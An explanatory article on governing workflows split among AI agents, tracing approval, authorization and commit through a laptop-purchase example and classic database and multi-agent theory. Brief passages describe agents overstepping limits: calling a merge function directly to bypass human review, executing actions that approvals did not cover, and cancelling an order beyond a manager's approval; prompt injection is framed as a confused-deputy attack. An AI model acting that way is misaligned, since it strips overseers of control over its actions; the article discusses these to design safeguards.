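# Governing multi-step workflows split among several AI agents and software systems

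## How a task split among agents is approved and carried out

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that chooses actions and carries them out through other software. When a company splits a job among several agents, each takes some of the steps. For example, one may compare prices while another sets the money aside. Computer scientists call the steps, with their order and conditions, a workflow. Governing a workflow means deciding which steps may happen, in what order, when their effects become final, and what to do if only some of them succeed.

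Database researchers had answers to much of this by the early 1980s, and much of the vocabulary comes from them. Agents make the problem harder because nobody writes the steps down in advance. In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out that in conventional distributed software, a programmer fixes in code which component calls which. An agent works this out as it runs, from text that mixes its user's instructions with whatever it has just read. Much of the 2026 research consists of preprints (papers posted before peer review) in which researchers test their own prototypes.

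### Agents, tools and orchestrators

A language model only produces text. To do anything else, it needs a tool, a function that other software offers, such as a database query or a payment. Under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, the model picks a tool and fills in the details, a client program sends the request, and a server runs it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 tools that developers created for this protocol in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, a growing share of which act on the world.

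An orchestrator assigns the steps to agents and tracks their progress. It can be an ordinary program with a fixed plan, or it can use a language model to create the plan. Surapani and colleagues describe a chain of authority that runs from the human user to the organisation deploying the system, then to the orchestrator, its sub-agents and finally the tools. They warn against treating the orchestrator as a trusted decision-maker just because it sits above the other agents.

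### An order for 40 laptops

A hypothetical purchase shows how these parts work together. A company with a budget of $60,000 wants 40 laptops at $1,200 each, for a total of $48,000. A sourcing agent picks the supplier, and a budget agent reserves the $48,000 in the company's accounts. Company rules require a manager to approve any order of $25,000 or more, so the workflow pauses for her decision. Once she approves, an ordering agent places the order in the supplier's system, where cancelling costs $500. Finally, a warehouse agent emails the warehouse that a delivery is coming.

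### Five events that look like one

Turning a wish for laptops into a binding order involves five distinct steps: an agent proposes the order, someone approves it, a rule authorizes it, a tool executes it, and its effect becomes final. These steps are easy to confuse because a single line of code can do nearly all of them in a small program.

A proposal is an action that an agent has asked to take but that has not yet been carried out. In an example from *Deny Without Disabling* (2026), one agent holds the digits 12, another holds 34, and a third joins them into the access code 1234. Sending the access code to whoever asked for it is only a proposal until it passes a gate made of ordinary, predictable software, and then it becomes an executed action. The system records proposals and executed actions separately. If it recorded only executed actions, the laptop company could not tell an agent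 that tried to overspend and was blocked from one that never tried.

An approval is a decision by a person or a designated reviewer that permits a particular action. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, there "SHOULD" always be a human who can deny a tool call. In standards language, "SHOULD" marks a recommendation, and each application can decide whether and how to ask. People also tire of being asked, or come to trust the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined the use of Claude Code, its programming agent, which by default requests approval for each action. New users had switched to fully automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 previous sessions had done so in more than 40%. Under that setting, nobody reviews each action before it runs, so any control has to come from rules or from a user who interrupts.

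Authorization is the wider question of whether the rules and grants in force allow the action. Zhou and Zhang define authority as the scope of what someone may access and bring about, and a permission as one specific operation that a policy allows. In their terms, a grant passes part of a user's authority to an agent under stated conditions, and an approval permits a sensitive operation or widens the grant. Whether the laptop order is authorized depends on the $25,000 rule, the $60,000 budget, the ordering agent's right to use the supplier's system and the manager's approval. A $900 order for keyboards can be authorized without any approval. If the rules give someone no say in purchases, that person's yes doesn't authorize an order. Authentication establishes who is making a request, so the supplier's system may confirm that the request comes from the ordering agent without establishing whether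 the company allowed this order.

*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) illustrates the same distinctions with a reimbursement. An agent may be allowed to pass on a claim that the reimbursement was approved, but have no right to sign the approval and no access to the payment tool. The paper therefore describes a system with three separate maps: who can send messages to whom, whose endorsement authorizes each protected change, and who can carry it out.

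Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, argues that existing agent frameworks go straight from proposing an action to executing it (running the tool), with no mandatory check on whether that particular action may run. Fatmi's company, Faramesh Labs, builds such a check. Some frameworks do offer an approval step, so the claim is too broad if it means that none do. The stronger criticism is that an agent can often bypass that step. *Guarded Commits* (2026) considers a programming agent that wants to merge its code into a shared project after a person has reviewed it. If the agent holds a credential for the merge function, it can call that function directly, regardless of the review. The component that checks the approval must therefore hold the credential instead of the agent.

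To commit is to make an effect final. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) places the commit boundary at the last point where the system can still withhold the effect. For the laptops, the ordering agent may execute several calls to fill in an order form, and the commit comes when the supplier's system accepts the form. For an email, execution and commit happen at nearly the same time. One call can also have final effects that nobody considered. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an approved database update that succeeds and leaves behind a notification that nobody approved.

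### What can be undone

The database researcher Jim Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, took the idea of a transaction from contract law, where a deal binds either all the parties or none. A computer transaction either commits, and its effects persist even if the machine fails, or aborts, and none of its effects survive. This works only if the system can undo actions, so Gray sorted them by whether they need to be undone and whether they can be. Unprotected actions, such as writing to a temporary file, need no undoing. Protected actions, such as ordinary database changes, can be undone and must be if the transaction aborts. "Real" actions cannot be undone once they have happened, and his examples were cash dispensers and airplane wings.

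Gray wrote that once a transaction has committed, it can be corrected only by another transaction. For example, an employer that has underpaid someone makes a second payment. He called this a compensating transaction, and it later became the basis of sagas, which are chains of separately committed steps, each with a compensating transaction ready.

The laptop order has one effect of each sort. The budget agent can release its reservation and leave the accounts as they were. The company can offset the order by cancelling it, but it loses $500. The email is irreversible because, even if a correction follows, the warehouse staff have read the first message and may already have cleared the shelves.

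Irreversible actions seem to be a small part of what agents do. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents and found that 0.8% appeared irreversible, typically messages to customers, and that 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. Anthropic's own model classified the calls and sometimes misclassified them as having human involvement, and the data cover only one provider from late 2025 to early 2026. A more important limitation here is that the 0.8% figure counts individual calls rather than workflows. If a workflow makes 100 calls and ends by sending an irreversible email, only 1% of its calls are irreversible, but every run has an effect that can't be undone. Anthropic could not link the calls into workflows, so the share of workflows with at least one irreversible step is unknown and could be far higher than 0.8%.

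Software can take more care with irreversible steps only if it can identify them. A post on tool annotations from the Model Context Protocol (2026) project describes four labels that a tool's provider can attach: whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it reaches outside systems. An unlabelled tool is treated as the riskier case on all four. The labels are only hints, and a provider can mark a tool that deletes files as read-only, so the specification requires clients to treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. None of the four labels marks a step as irreversible, either. "Destructive" is the opposite of "additive", and an email adds a message and destroys nothing. On a plain reading, a provider could honestly label the warehouse email non-destructive, and a client that asks for confirmation only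 before destructive calls would send it without asking.

### Requests that arrive twice

If the ordering agent sends the order and gets no reply, either the order never arrived, or it arrived and the reply was lost. If the agent resends the order in the second case, the company will have ordered the laptops twice and will owe $96,000 for 80 of them.

The usual protection against carrying out a retried request twice is an idempotency key, an identifier that the sender attaches to the request and repeats on every retry so that the receiving system can recognise it. Stripe, a payment company, saves the outcome of the first request under each key and returns it for every later request with that key, according to its documentation page *Idempotent requests*. This includes failures, so a sender that receives a stored server error will keep receiving it until it uses a new key. Support for idempotency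 keys varies between services. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026), which is still an Internet-Draft, proposes a common format for web requests.

This method is harder to apply to agents than to conventional programs, which retry by sending the same request again. Zhou and Zhang observe that an agent faced with a timeout may reconsider and change the details, split the request or switch to another tool. The new attempt then no longer carries the old key, and the supplier treats it as an unrelated order. The orchestrator could issue the key for the step "buy these 40 laptops" and require it however the agent rephrases the request, but that does not help if the agent turns to a different supplier, whose system has no record of the key.

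Zhou and Zhang note that a service can use a key to suppress duplicates without reporting whether the original request went through. Until the company finds out, it has to treat the $48,000 as possibly spent.

### Dependencies, hashes and signatures

The manager's approval depends on things that can change after she gives it: the price, the choice of supplier, the money left in the budget, the purchasing rules and her own position. Each is a dependency, meaning a fact, file, rule or grant that must still hold for the approval to be justified. (Santos-Grueiro calls such facts premises and uses "dependency" only for earlier steps that have to finish first.) To notice a change, software needs a reliable way to compare what the manager saw with what is about to happen. It can do this with two standard cryptographic tools.

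A cryptographic hash function turns any file or message into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing one character of the input gives a very different one. Finding two inputs with the same hash is so hard in practice that matching hashes count as evidence that the contents are identical.

A digital signature is a string that someone computes from a message with a secret key and that others can check with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that message, but not that the message is true or that the signer had the right to decide.

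Fatmi traces one email through a system that uses both. The agent's request comes in three versions that differ only in field order, a stray space and an empty extra field. The system reduces all three to one standard form, so they get the same hash. It then looks up the current policy, version 12, hashes its own current state, and decides to defer to a human. It writes the decision into a log in which each record includes the hash of the one before, so that a later alteration would show. The component that sends email accepts only a signed permit that contains the request's hash. When Fatmi reruns the request under a tightened policy or a changed state, the system denies it.

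Fatmi's system also uses the request's hash to catch duplicates. In a test on a single workstation, a million copies of one request led to no double execution. The test would not show that this method can also block intentional repeat orders. If the company wanted a second, identical order of 40 laptops, the two requests would have the same hash, and the system would treat the second as a duplicate unless something in it differed. The system needs a separate identifier to tell whether the company meant to order once or twice.

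### How the laptop order can fail

Even if each agent in the example works as its maker intended, the purchase as a whole can go wrong in at least six ways.

- The budget agent reserves $48,000, the supplier then rejects the order, and the money stays locked up for laptops that will never come.
- An agent buying $20,000 of desks reads the same $60,000 balance at the same moment as the budget agent, and together they commit the company to $68,000.
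- The manager approves at $1,200 a laptop, the price rises to $1,400 overnight, and the order goes out at $56,000, still within the budget, on the strength of a decision she made about a different price.
- The manager approves 40 laptops from one supplier, and the workflow counts her approval towards an order from another.
- The ordering agent receives a message that the manager has approved and places the order, although she has never seen the request.
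- The company buys the laptops in two orders of 20, each for $24,000 and each within the rules, and no manager looks at a purchase of $48,000.

Some of these failures have already occurred in deployed products. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories about three agent products, describing flaws that have all since been fixed. In 12, an approval did not cover the action the system then executed. In the other five, an approval stayed in force after the facts behind it had changed, for example because a script was rewritten or a policy became stricter. Advisories include only failures that someone found and reported, so they show that such failures occur but are little help in estimating how often.

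## Committing together, undoing and promising, 1978 to 2001

When the company has reserved its $48,000 but has no order, or has an order that the warehouse has no record of, some of the purchase's effects are final and others are not. This is usually called partial commitment. Between the 1970s and 2001, researchers developed three main ways to handle it. The participants can make all their effects final together. They can make each effect final as they go and offset the earlier ones if a later step fails. Or, if they have different owners, they can make promises to each other and agree on a penalty for breaking them. Each approach requires less cooperation than the one before and guarantees less.

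### Two-phase commit

Two-phase commit makes several databases either all accept a change or all discard it. Gray (1978) gave the classic description in *Notes on data base operating systems*. *Atomic Commit* (2009), a set of UC San Diego course slides, credits the first design to Nico Garzado, who worked on it at IBM in 1971 for Italy's social security department.

Suppose the laptop purchase has to change three databases: the company's accounts, the supplier's order book and the warehouse's delivery schedule. (For now, the warehouse agent books a delivery slot instead of sending its email.) Each database is a participant, and one program acts as the coordinator. They go through four steps:

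1. The coordinator asks every participant to prepare. Each one does its part of the work provisionally, locks the records involved, and writes enough to disk that it could still either finish or undo the work after a crash.
2. Each participant votes. A no ends the purchase. A participant that votes yes gives up the right to back out on its own.
3. If every vote is yes, the coordinator writes "commit" to its log on disk. From that moment the purchase will happen. If any vote is no, or a vote does not arrive in time, the coordinator decides to abort.
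4. The coordinator tells the participants, which make their changes final or discard them and then release their locks.

The first phase consists of preparing and voting, and the second consists of deciding and telling. *Consensus on Transaction Commit* (Gray and Lamport, 2004) gives two rules that such a protocol must guarantee. A participant that has committed or aborted stays that way forever, and one participant can never have committed while another has aborted. If one of N participants starts the process, a successful run takes 3N − 1 messages, so the laptop purchase needs eight.

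If the supplier is out of stock, its system votes no, the coordinator aborts, and the accounts system drops the $48,000 reservation. The balance was locked, so no other program saw the reservation, and an agent waiting to buy desks then reads the full $60,000. If the supplier's system crashes before voting, the coordinator times out and aborts, with the same result. If the system crashes just after voting yes, the coordinator can still commit. When the supplier's system restarts, it finds the prepared order on its disk, retrieves the coordinator's decision, and carries it out.

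The weak point is the coordinator. Suppose all three participants have voted yes and the coordinator then crashes. The accounts system can't safely commit, because the coordinator may have decided to abort. It can't safely abort either, because the coordinator may have logged "commit" and told the supplier, which may already be packing laptops. It can ask the other participants, but unless one of them has heard the decision, it has to wait, with the balance locked, until the coordinator comes back. *Nonblocking Commit Protocols* (Skeen, 1981) describes a case in which the coordinator and one participant both fail, and the remaining participant can't find out whether the failed one had committed.

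An email can't be included in the vote because it can't be sent provisionally. The system has to wait until the coordinator has logged the decision to commit before sending it.

### Skeen's extra step

Skeen asked which protocols never leave a working participant waiting for a crashed one. For each state a participant can be in, he listed the states the others could be in at the same time. He also called a state "committable" if a participant can reach it only after everyone has voted yes. He then proved that a protocol never blocks if and only if two conditions hold:

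- No state is compatible both with another participant having committed and with another having aborted.
- No participant can be in a state that isn't committable while another has already committed.

In two-phase commit, a participant that has voted yes and is waiting for the decision violates both conditions. Skeen fixed this with three-phase commit, which adds a "prepare to commit" state between waiting and committing. Once all the votes are yes, the coordinator tells everyone to prepare to commit. It tells them to commit only after they have all acknowledged that message.

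If the coordinator fails, the surviving participants choose a backup coordinator, which decides from its own state alone. If the backup is still waiting, it can safely abort, because nobody could have committed without the original coordinator first receiving the backup's acknowledgement. If the backup has reached "prepare to commit", everyone voted yes and someone may already have committed, so it commits. Before announcing the decision, the backup moves all the other survivors into its own state, so that if it fails too, the next backup will decide the same way.

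The extra round of messages adds a lot of overhead, and Skeen suggested that only a few sites, though more than two, need to run the longer protocol. A bigger limitation is his assumption that the network never fails and reliably reports when a site has crashed. Suppose the coordinator crashes after only the supplier has received "prepare to commit", and the connection between the two companies goes down at the same moment. Each side concludes that the other has crashed. The supplier appoints itself backup and commits, while the accounts and the warehouse, which are still waiting, abort. The supplier then ships 40 laptops to a company that has no record of buying them.

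Gray and Lamport criticized the non-blocking protocols that others had proposed by 2004. They knew of none with both a complete algorithm and a proof that it met a clearly stated condition. They pointed out that a standard textbook didn't explain what a participant should do when two processes both claim to be the coordinator. They thought preventing that situation was as hard as solving the commit problem itself.

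### What the impossibility result rules out

In 1985, Fischer, Lynch and Paterson's *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* proved that some of this difficulty is unavoidable. The result, known as FLP, concerns a group of processes that must all settle on the same value, 0 or 1. Processes may run at any speed and messages may take any length of time, though every message eventually arrives. There are no synchronized clocks, and the other processes cannot distinguish a dead process from a slow one. Under these conditions, no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision if even one process might stop.

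The proof has two parts. In the first, the starting points are lined up, from one where every process begins with 0 to one where every process begins with 1, so that neighbours differ in a single process's value. If each starting point led to a fixed outcome, the outcome would have to change somewhere between two neighbours. But if the one process in which they differ stays silent, the others can't tell the two starting points apart and must reach the same decision from both. So at least one starting point leaves both outcomes possible.

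Second, Fischer and colleagues show that the group can always be kept undecided. From any undecided situation, any waiting message can be delivered through some order of events that leaves the group still undecided. Repeating this with the oldest waiting message each time gives a run in which every message arrives and every process keeps working, but no process ever decides. This can happen even though no process dies, because any process might have died and the others can therefore never safely wait for a particular one.

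Every commit protocol in such a system therefore has a "window of vulnerability", a period in which one slow or unreachable process can delay the whole protocol indefinitely. Database engineers already suspected this from experience.

Under FLP, a protocol can still guarantee that no two participants ever decide differently, as long as it does not also guarantee that they will decide. The result does not apply once a system may use reliable time limits. Fischer and colleagues stressed that the problem may still be solvable in practice, with more realistic assumptions about timing or with a weaker goal, such as reaching a decision with probability 1. They also gave a protocol that always decides if more than half of the processes are alive at the start and none dies later.

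Gray and Lamport's Paxos Commit uses this room. It replaces the single coordinator with 2F + 1 coordinators and keeps going as long as F + 1 are working, so three coordinators can survive the loss of one. The coordinators record each participant's vote, and a record counts once a majority holds it. If the lead coordinator fails, a new leader first reads the records of a majority. Any two majorities share at least one member, so the new leader will find any outcome that may already count, and it must keep that outcome. If two coordinators both act as leader, they may delay each other, but they can't produce different decisions. Progress still depends on one leader being in contact with a majority for long enough, which is how Paxos Commit stays consistent with FLP. Two-phase commit is the special case where F = 0.

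Another option is to copy each participant's state onto several machines. *Consus* (2016) describes Google's Spanner database as running ordinary two-phase commit between participants replicated in this way, and *The Computer System Trail* (2026) considers this often preferable to the extra phase. Participants without such copies can still become blocked. *Fast Commitment for Geo-Distributed Transactions via Decentralized Co-coordinators* (2023) still gives blocked participants, and the locks they hold, as a reason to design new protocols.

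### Sagas

All these protocols require every participant to prepare, lock its records and then follow someone else's decision. A company can require this of its own databases, but a supplier has little reason to let a customer's software lock 40 laptops in its order book, especially while the customer's manager takes a day to decide. The customer's own accounts would stay locked for just as long, so no other agent could spend from the budget.

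Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, dealt with work that takes too long for locks. The steps of a saga, T1 to Tn, each commit as soon as they finish, and the programmer writes a compensation, C1 to Cn, for each one that may need reversing. The system then guarantees one of two outcomes. Either the whole sequence runs:

T1, T2, ..., Tn

or it stops after some step j and the compensations run in reverse order:

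T1, T2, ..., Tj, Cj, ..., C2, C1

Undoing the steps in reverse order matters because a later step may depend on an earlier one. If the company released its money before cancelling the order, another agent could spend that money while the company still owed the supplier $48,000.

For the laptops, T1 reserves the money, T2 places the order and T3 emails the warehouse. The manager makes her decision after T1 commits and before T2 starts, so no database has to hold a lock while she thinks. If the supplier rejects the order, T1 has committed and T2 has not, so the system runs C1 and releases the $48,000. The company ends up with no laptops and its full budget, as it did under two-phase commit.

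What happens along the way is different, though. While the reservation stands, the balance that other agents see is $12,000. An agent that wants $20,000 of desks reads this and gives up. C1 later restores the money, but nothing brings the desk purchase back. The desk agent has acted on a laptop order that never went through. Database researchers call the missing property isolation, meaning that unfinished work is invisible to others. Sagas give it up deliberately, and Garcia-Molina and Salem did not try to find or reverse whatever other transactions had done after seeing a saga's intermediate results. (When several AI agents share files and accounts, the same loss of isolation causes trouble of its own.)

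A compensation usually can't just restore the old value, because others may have changed it in the meantime. Suppose someone buys $5,000 of chairs while the reservation is in force, leaving $7,000. C1 has to add $48,000, which gives $55,000. Restoring the $60,000 balance saved at the start would erase the record of the chair purchase. Some compensations also have lasting effects of their own, such as the $500 fee when C2 cancels the order. Garcia-Molina and Salem accepted even looser compensations, such as sending a second letter to explain that the first was a mistake, or a message to the bank to stop a cheque.

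A lost reply from the supplier is harder for a saga to handle than a refusal, because the orchestrator can't tell whether the order went through, and so whether it has to compensate for one step or two. Under two-phase commit, the supplier's system would hold a prepared order and request the decision. In a saga, the orchestrator has to look the order up, and an idempotency key helps only if the supplier lets customers search by it. If the orchestrator sends a cancellation without first finding the order, the cancellation may arrive before the delayed order does. The supplier must then record the cancellation and refuse the order when it arrives, or the company will buy laptops it meant to cancel.

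Compensations can fail too. The supplier may refuse to cancel because the laptops have shipped, or the code for C2 may have a bug. If the saga stopped there, the purchase would be neither complete nor fully reversed, which the guarantee excludes. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggested either running a spare version of the compensation, written differently, or having a person repair the problem and let the saga continue. They noted that the saga holds no locks during the repair, so the delay does little harm to others. Still, the guarantee holds only if every compensation the system needs eventually succeeds. For a shipped order, that depends on the supplier's returns policy, which the company's software doesn't control.

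They also described forward recovery, in which a saga saves its progress at certain points and, after a crash, resumes from the last saved point instead of reversing everything. If every step is certain to succeed after enough attempts, the saga needs no compensations.

### The pivot rule

Few real workflows consist only of steps that can be offset, or only of steps that will succeed in the end. Mehrotra, Rastogi and colleagues (1992), in *A Transaction Model for Multidatabase Systems*, showed how to combine them. They were working on transactions across databases with separate owners, who would not agree to hold a prepared state for each other. Their model, which belongs to a family called flexible transactions, has three types of step:

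- A compensatable step can be offset after it commits.
- A retriable step will succeed if the system tries it enough times.
- A pivot is neither of these. It might fail, and once it has committed there is no offsetting it.

The compensatable steps must run first, then at most one pivot, and then the retriable steps. If anything fails before the pivot commits, including the pivot itself, the system compensates for the steps already completed. Once the pivot has committed, the system retries the remaining steps until they succeed. The decision to go ahead therefore depends on one step in one database, which can commit it without coordinating with the others.

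This fails when there are two pivots, such as a non-refundable laptop order and a non-refundable booking with a firm that will install the laptops. If the laptop order commits and the installer turns out to be full, the company can neither undo the order nor guarantee that the workflow will finish. To avoid this, it would have to make one of the two steps compensatable, for example by paying the installer to hold a date, or find an installer that is sure to accept.

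The original laptop workflow already follows the rule. The reservation is compensatable, and the order can serve as the pivot if the company would rather not pay $500 to cancel it. The email is retriable because the sender can try again until the mail server accepts it. Emailing the warehouse before placing the order would save a few minutes, but if the supplier then rejected the order, staff would be clearing shelves for nothing and the company could only apologise.

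The steps have to be labelled correctly, and the right labels depend on the outside world as much as on the code. An email will get through eventually if the agent keeps retrying, but a warehouse with no free space won't accept 40 laptops however many times it tries. A step can also stop being compensatable, for instance when a supplier allows cancellations for only 24 hours. In the 1990s a programmer would label the steps before anything ran. When a language model picks the steps as it goes, a person or a system has to label them during the run.

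### Asking for bids and making commitments

Two-phase commit and sagas both assume that the participants will cooperate to complete the workflow and follow the protocol. Researchers in distributed artificial intelligence instead began by asking how separate programs could divide up work when no central planner had information on which of them were free or able to do it.

*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) assigns tasks among programs the way businesses award contracts. A program with a task to hand out, called the manager, announces it to other programs. The announcement specifies which programs are eligible, what a bid should contain, and a deadline. Other programs compare the task with others they could do, and some send bids. The manager awards a contract to one or more bidders, which report back when they have finished. A contractor can also split its task and become the manager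 of smaller contracts. Smith's main example was a network of sensors tracking vehicles, in which nodes handed out the jobs of watching an area and combining the signals.

The sourcing agent could find its laptop supplier in the same way, but a difficulty arises after the award. In Smith's protocol, a manager could end a contract early with a termination message, and the contractor would drop the work and any subcontracts. This was reasonable for sensors with a single owner, since the contractor had no interests of its own to protect. An outside supplier that has set aside 40 laptops loses something when the buyer cancels. Bidders face a similar problem. A supplier with 40 laptops in stock may bid on three jobs in the hope of winning one, then win two and be unable to fill both.

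The parties need a clear record of who has promised what before they can deal with broken promises. *An Ontology for Commitments in Multiagent Systems* (Singh, 1999) treats a commitment as an object with defined parts. The debtor is the agent that owes something to another agent, the creditor, and the condition is what the debtor must bring about. The paper also includes the wider group or institution whose rules apply, such as a marketplace. For the laptops, the supplier is the debtor, the company is the creditor, and the condition is the delivery of 40 laptops at $1,200 each. In later versions, a commitment could also depend on something happening first, such as payment.

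Six operations change a commitment:

| Operation | What happens | In the laptop order |
|---|---|---|
| Create | The debtor takes on the commitment | The supplier accepts the order |
| Discharge | The debtor brings about the condition | The supplier delivers the laptops |
| Cancel | The debtor withdraws | The supplier backs out |
| Release | The creditor lets the debtor off | The company no longer wants the laptops |
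| Delegate | A new debtor takes over | A partner firm will deliver instead |
| Assign | A new creditor takes over | The laptops will go to a subsidiary |

Cancelling and releasing both end the commitment without a delivery, but only cancelling wrongs the other party. A message like "order closed" doesn't show which happened. Earlier theories of communication between agents often defined a promise by what the sender believed or intended, which an outsider can't check when different companies have written the agents. Commitments depend on what others can observe, so an auditor who sees that the supplier accepted the order and never delivered can establish a breach without looking inside the supplier's software.

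A yes vote in two-phase commit is also a commitment in this sense. The participant is the debtor, and the protocol gives it no way to cancel, so it gets stuck when the coordinator fails. Singh allowed debtors to cancel and used further commitments to define what they then owe, such as a replacement or a payment. A record of commitments can show that a supplier broke one but can't force the supplier to meet it.

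### Paying to break a promise

Sandholm and Lesser proposed leveled commitment contracts in 1996 and gave the full analysis in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (2001). Such a contract sets a penalty for each side, and either side may withdraw by paying its penalty, without giving a reason. A binding contract, by contrast, holds both sides to the deal even after it has become bad for both. A contract could instead list in advance every event that would change its terms, but such a list can never be complete, and some events, like a private offer from another customer, are visible to only one side.

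Suppose a supplier has agreed to do a job for 100 that will cost it 80, so it expects to earn 20. A rival customer then offers 130 for the same work, and the supplier has time for only one of the two jobs. If the penalty for withdrawing is 20, breaking the promise earns the supplier 130 − 80 − 20 = 30, which is 10 more than keeping the promise would, so it withdraws.

Whether the original buyer is also better off depends on what a replacement costs. Suppose another supplier will do the job for 110. The buyer pays 110 and receives the penalty of 20, for a net cost of 90 instead of 100. Both sides have gained 10, and the rival customer's job gets done too.

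Both sides gain from a withdrawal if the penalty is more than the buyer's extra cost of finding a replacement and less than the extra money the rival is offering, which here means between 10 and 30. If the replacement costs 125, the buyer's extra cost is 25, so a penalty of 20 leaves the buyer 5 worse off while the supplier still gains 10. A penalty of 27 would have left both ahead. If the replacement costs 140, no penalty can benefit both, because the buyer's extra cost of 40 exceeds the extra 30 the supplier could earn. With a penalty of 20, the supplier withdraws anyway, gaining 10 while the buyer loses 20. A penalty above 30 would have prevented this. The two sides have to set the penalty before they know the replacement cost or the rival's offer, so one that looks sensible when they sign can turn out too low or too high.

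The option to leave also makes some agents more willing to sign. Suppose the supplier sees a 45% chance of the 130 offer and would otherwise have no work. Staying free is worth 45% of 50, or 22.5, which is more than the 20 it would earn from a binding contract, so it refuses to sign. If it can leave by paying a penalty of 20, the contract is worth 45% of 30 plus 55% of 20, or 24.5, and it accepts. Here a higher price could also have persuaded it to sign a binding contract. Sandholm and Lesser proved that in some other cases no binding contract suits both sides but a leveled one does.

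So far only the supplier has had a reason to leave. Strategic waiting starts when both sides have one, because whoever withdraws first pays the penalty and whoever waits collects it. In this example, the supplier still has its offer of 130, and the buyer has found someone else who will do the job for 70. Either side can withdraw by paying the other 20, and if both withdraw, the penalties cancel out.

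| | Buyer stays | Buyer withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier stays | Supplier earns 20, buyer pays 100 | Supplier earns 70, buyer pays 90 |
| Supplier withdraws | Supplier earns 30, buyer pays 50 | Supplier earns 50, buyer pays 70 |

The contract is now bad for both parties, and ending it would create a combined gain of 60 whoever withdraws. But the supplier earns 70 if the buyer leaves first and only 30 if it has to leave on its own, so it has an incentive to wait. If the supplier withdraws, it gains 10 if the buyer would have stayed and loses 20 if the buyer was about to leave anyway. Withdrawing is therefore worthwhile only if the supplier thinks the chance of the buyer leaving is below one in three. The same calculation applies to the buyer.

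If they can't settle who should withdraw first, one stable outcome is for each to withdraw with a probability of 1/3. A contract that neither wants then survives with a probability of 4/9. Even so, the supplier earns about 37 on average and the buyer pays about 83, which is better for both than the 20 and 100 of a binding contract. This example assumes that each side knows about the other's offer. Sandholm and Lesser studied the harder case in which offers are private. They found the same reluctance to withdraw, but also found that leveled contracts can still raise both sides' expected gains.

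Their analysis assumes that the agents can estimate the chances of outside offers and that someone can collect the penalty. It also measures harm in money. In the laptop example, the supplier's $500 cancellation fee acts as a withdrawal penalty on the company, and it may cover the supplier's costs if the company cancels. If the supplier withdraws after the warehouse has cleared its shelves, the company has to pay for a replacement and run any compensations it has for the steps that followed the order. A fair penalty on the supplier would therefore rise as the purchase progresses.

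The model also treats the company as a single agent that decides whether to pay. Inside the company, the ordering agent might find a better price elsewhere and decide to pay the $500 to cancel the order. The manager approved a purchase of 40 laptops, but her approval does not clearly cover paying to cancel it.

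## Who may approve which step, 1987 to 2010

The ordering agent proposed cancelling the company's laptop order, which would cost $500, so someone else should decide whether to pay. Under a rule like this, who may approve one step depends on who performed another, so software has to look at more than one step to apply it. Between 1987 and 2010, computer security researchers went from asking whether a person may perform a step to asking whether the whole workflow can be completed with a permitted person performing each step.

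### Clark and Wilson's two rules

In a 1987 paper, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney compared military and commercial computer security. Military systems mainly protected secrets, so their rules governed who could read what. Businesses worried more about fraud and mistakes, so they needed rules about who could change their records and how. Clark and Wilson took two such rules from bookkeeping.

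The first is that people should change important records only through well-formed transactions. These are programs that someone has checked and always leave the records consistent. In double-entry bookkeeping, for example, every purchase changes two accounts that have to balance, so a one-sided entry shows up as an error. The system keeps a list of who may run which program on which records. A clerk at the laptop company could run the program that reserves money, but couldn't type in a new balance.

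The second is separation of duties, which means splitting a job into steps that different people must perform. In Clark and Wilson's example, also a purchase, one person authorizes the order, another records that the goods have arrived, a third records the invoice, and a fourth authorizes the payment. Someone who could do all four could order from a fake company and then pay it, but when the steps are split, the same fraud requires several people to conspire. Clark and Wilson applied this to the software too, so whoever certifies a program may not run it.

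NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* describes a three-day meeting that computer scientists and government agencies held that October in response to the paper.

### The confused deputy

Separation of duties fails if someone who may not perform a step can get a program to perform it for her. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how this happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, and name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write to any file in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. That directory also held the company's billing records. When a customer named the billing file as the destination for his debugging output, the compiler overwrote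 it.

The operating system found that the compiler had permission to write to the billing file. But the compiler had authority from two sources, Tymshare and the customer, and couldn't indicate which one it was using. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy. Making the compiler reject the billing file's name wouldn't have solved the problem, because the directory held other sensitive files and some users had good reasons to write there. Tymshare added a command for choosing between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

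Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and a customer without access to the billing records would have no capability for them to give. The signed tokens that agents now use to delegate authority build on this idea. Hardy left it as an exercise to show that ordinary access lists can't solve the problem. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capability systems and access-list systems are fundamentally different.

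The ordering agent could become a confused deputy in the same way. If an agent with no purchasing rights sends it an order and it complies, the supplier sees only a valid request from the ordering agent. Surapani and colleagues put prompt injection attacks, in which an agent treats text in a web page or email as instructions, in the same category. The attacker who wrote the text has no authority and acts with the user's. Capabilities help less here, because the attacker only needs the agent to misuse one it already holds for its job and doesn't have to supply his own.

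A system that separates duties has to track on whose behalf each step runs, as well as which program runs it. Otherwise a requester could approve her own purchase through an agent that is allowed to approve purchases.

### Rules that depend on who did what

The simplest way to separate duties is never to give anyone permission for two conflicting steps. This is static separation, and it can waste staff. In an office with four clerks, some can only prepare checks and the others can only issue them. Under dynamic separation, any clerk can do either job, but not both for the same check. This requires the system to record who performed each step.

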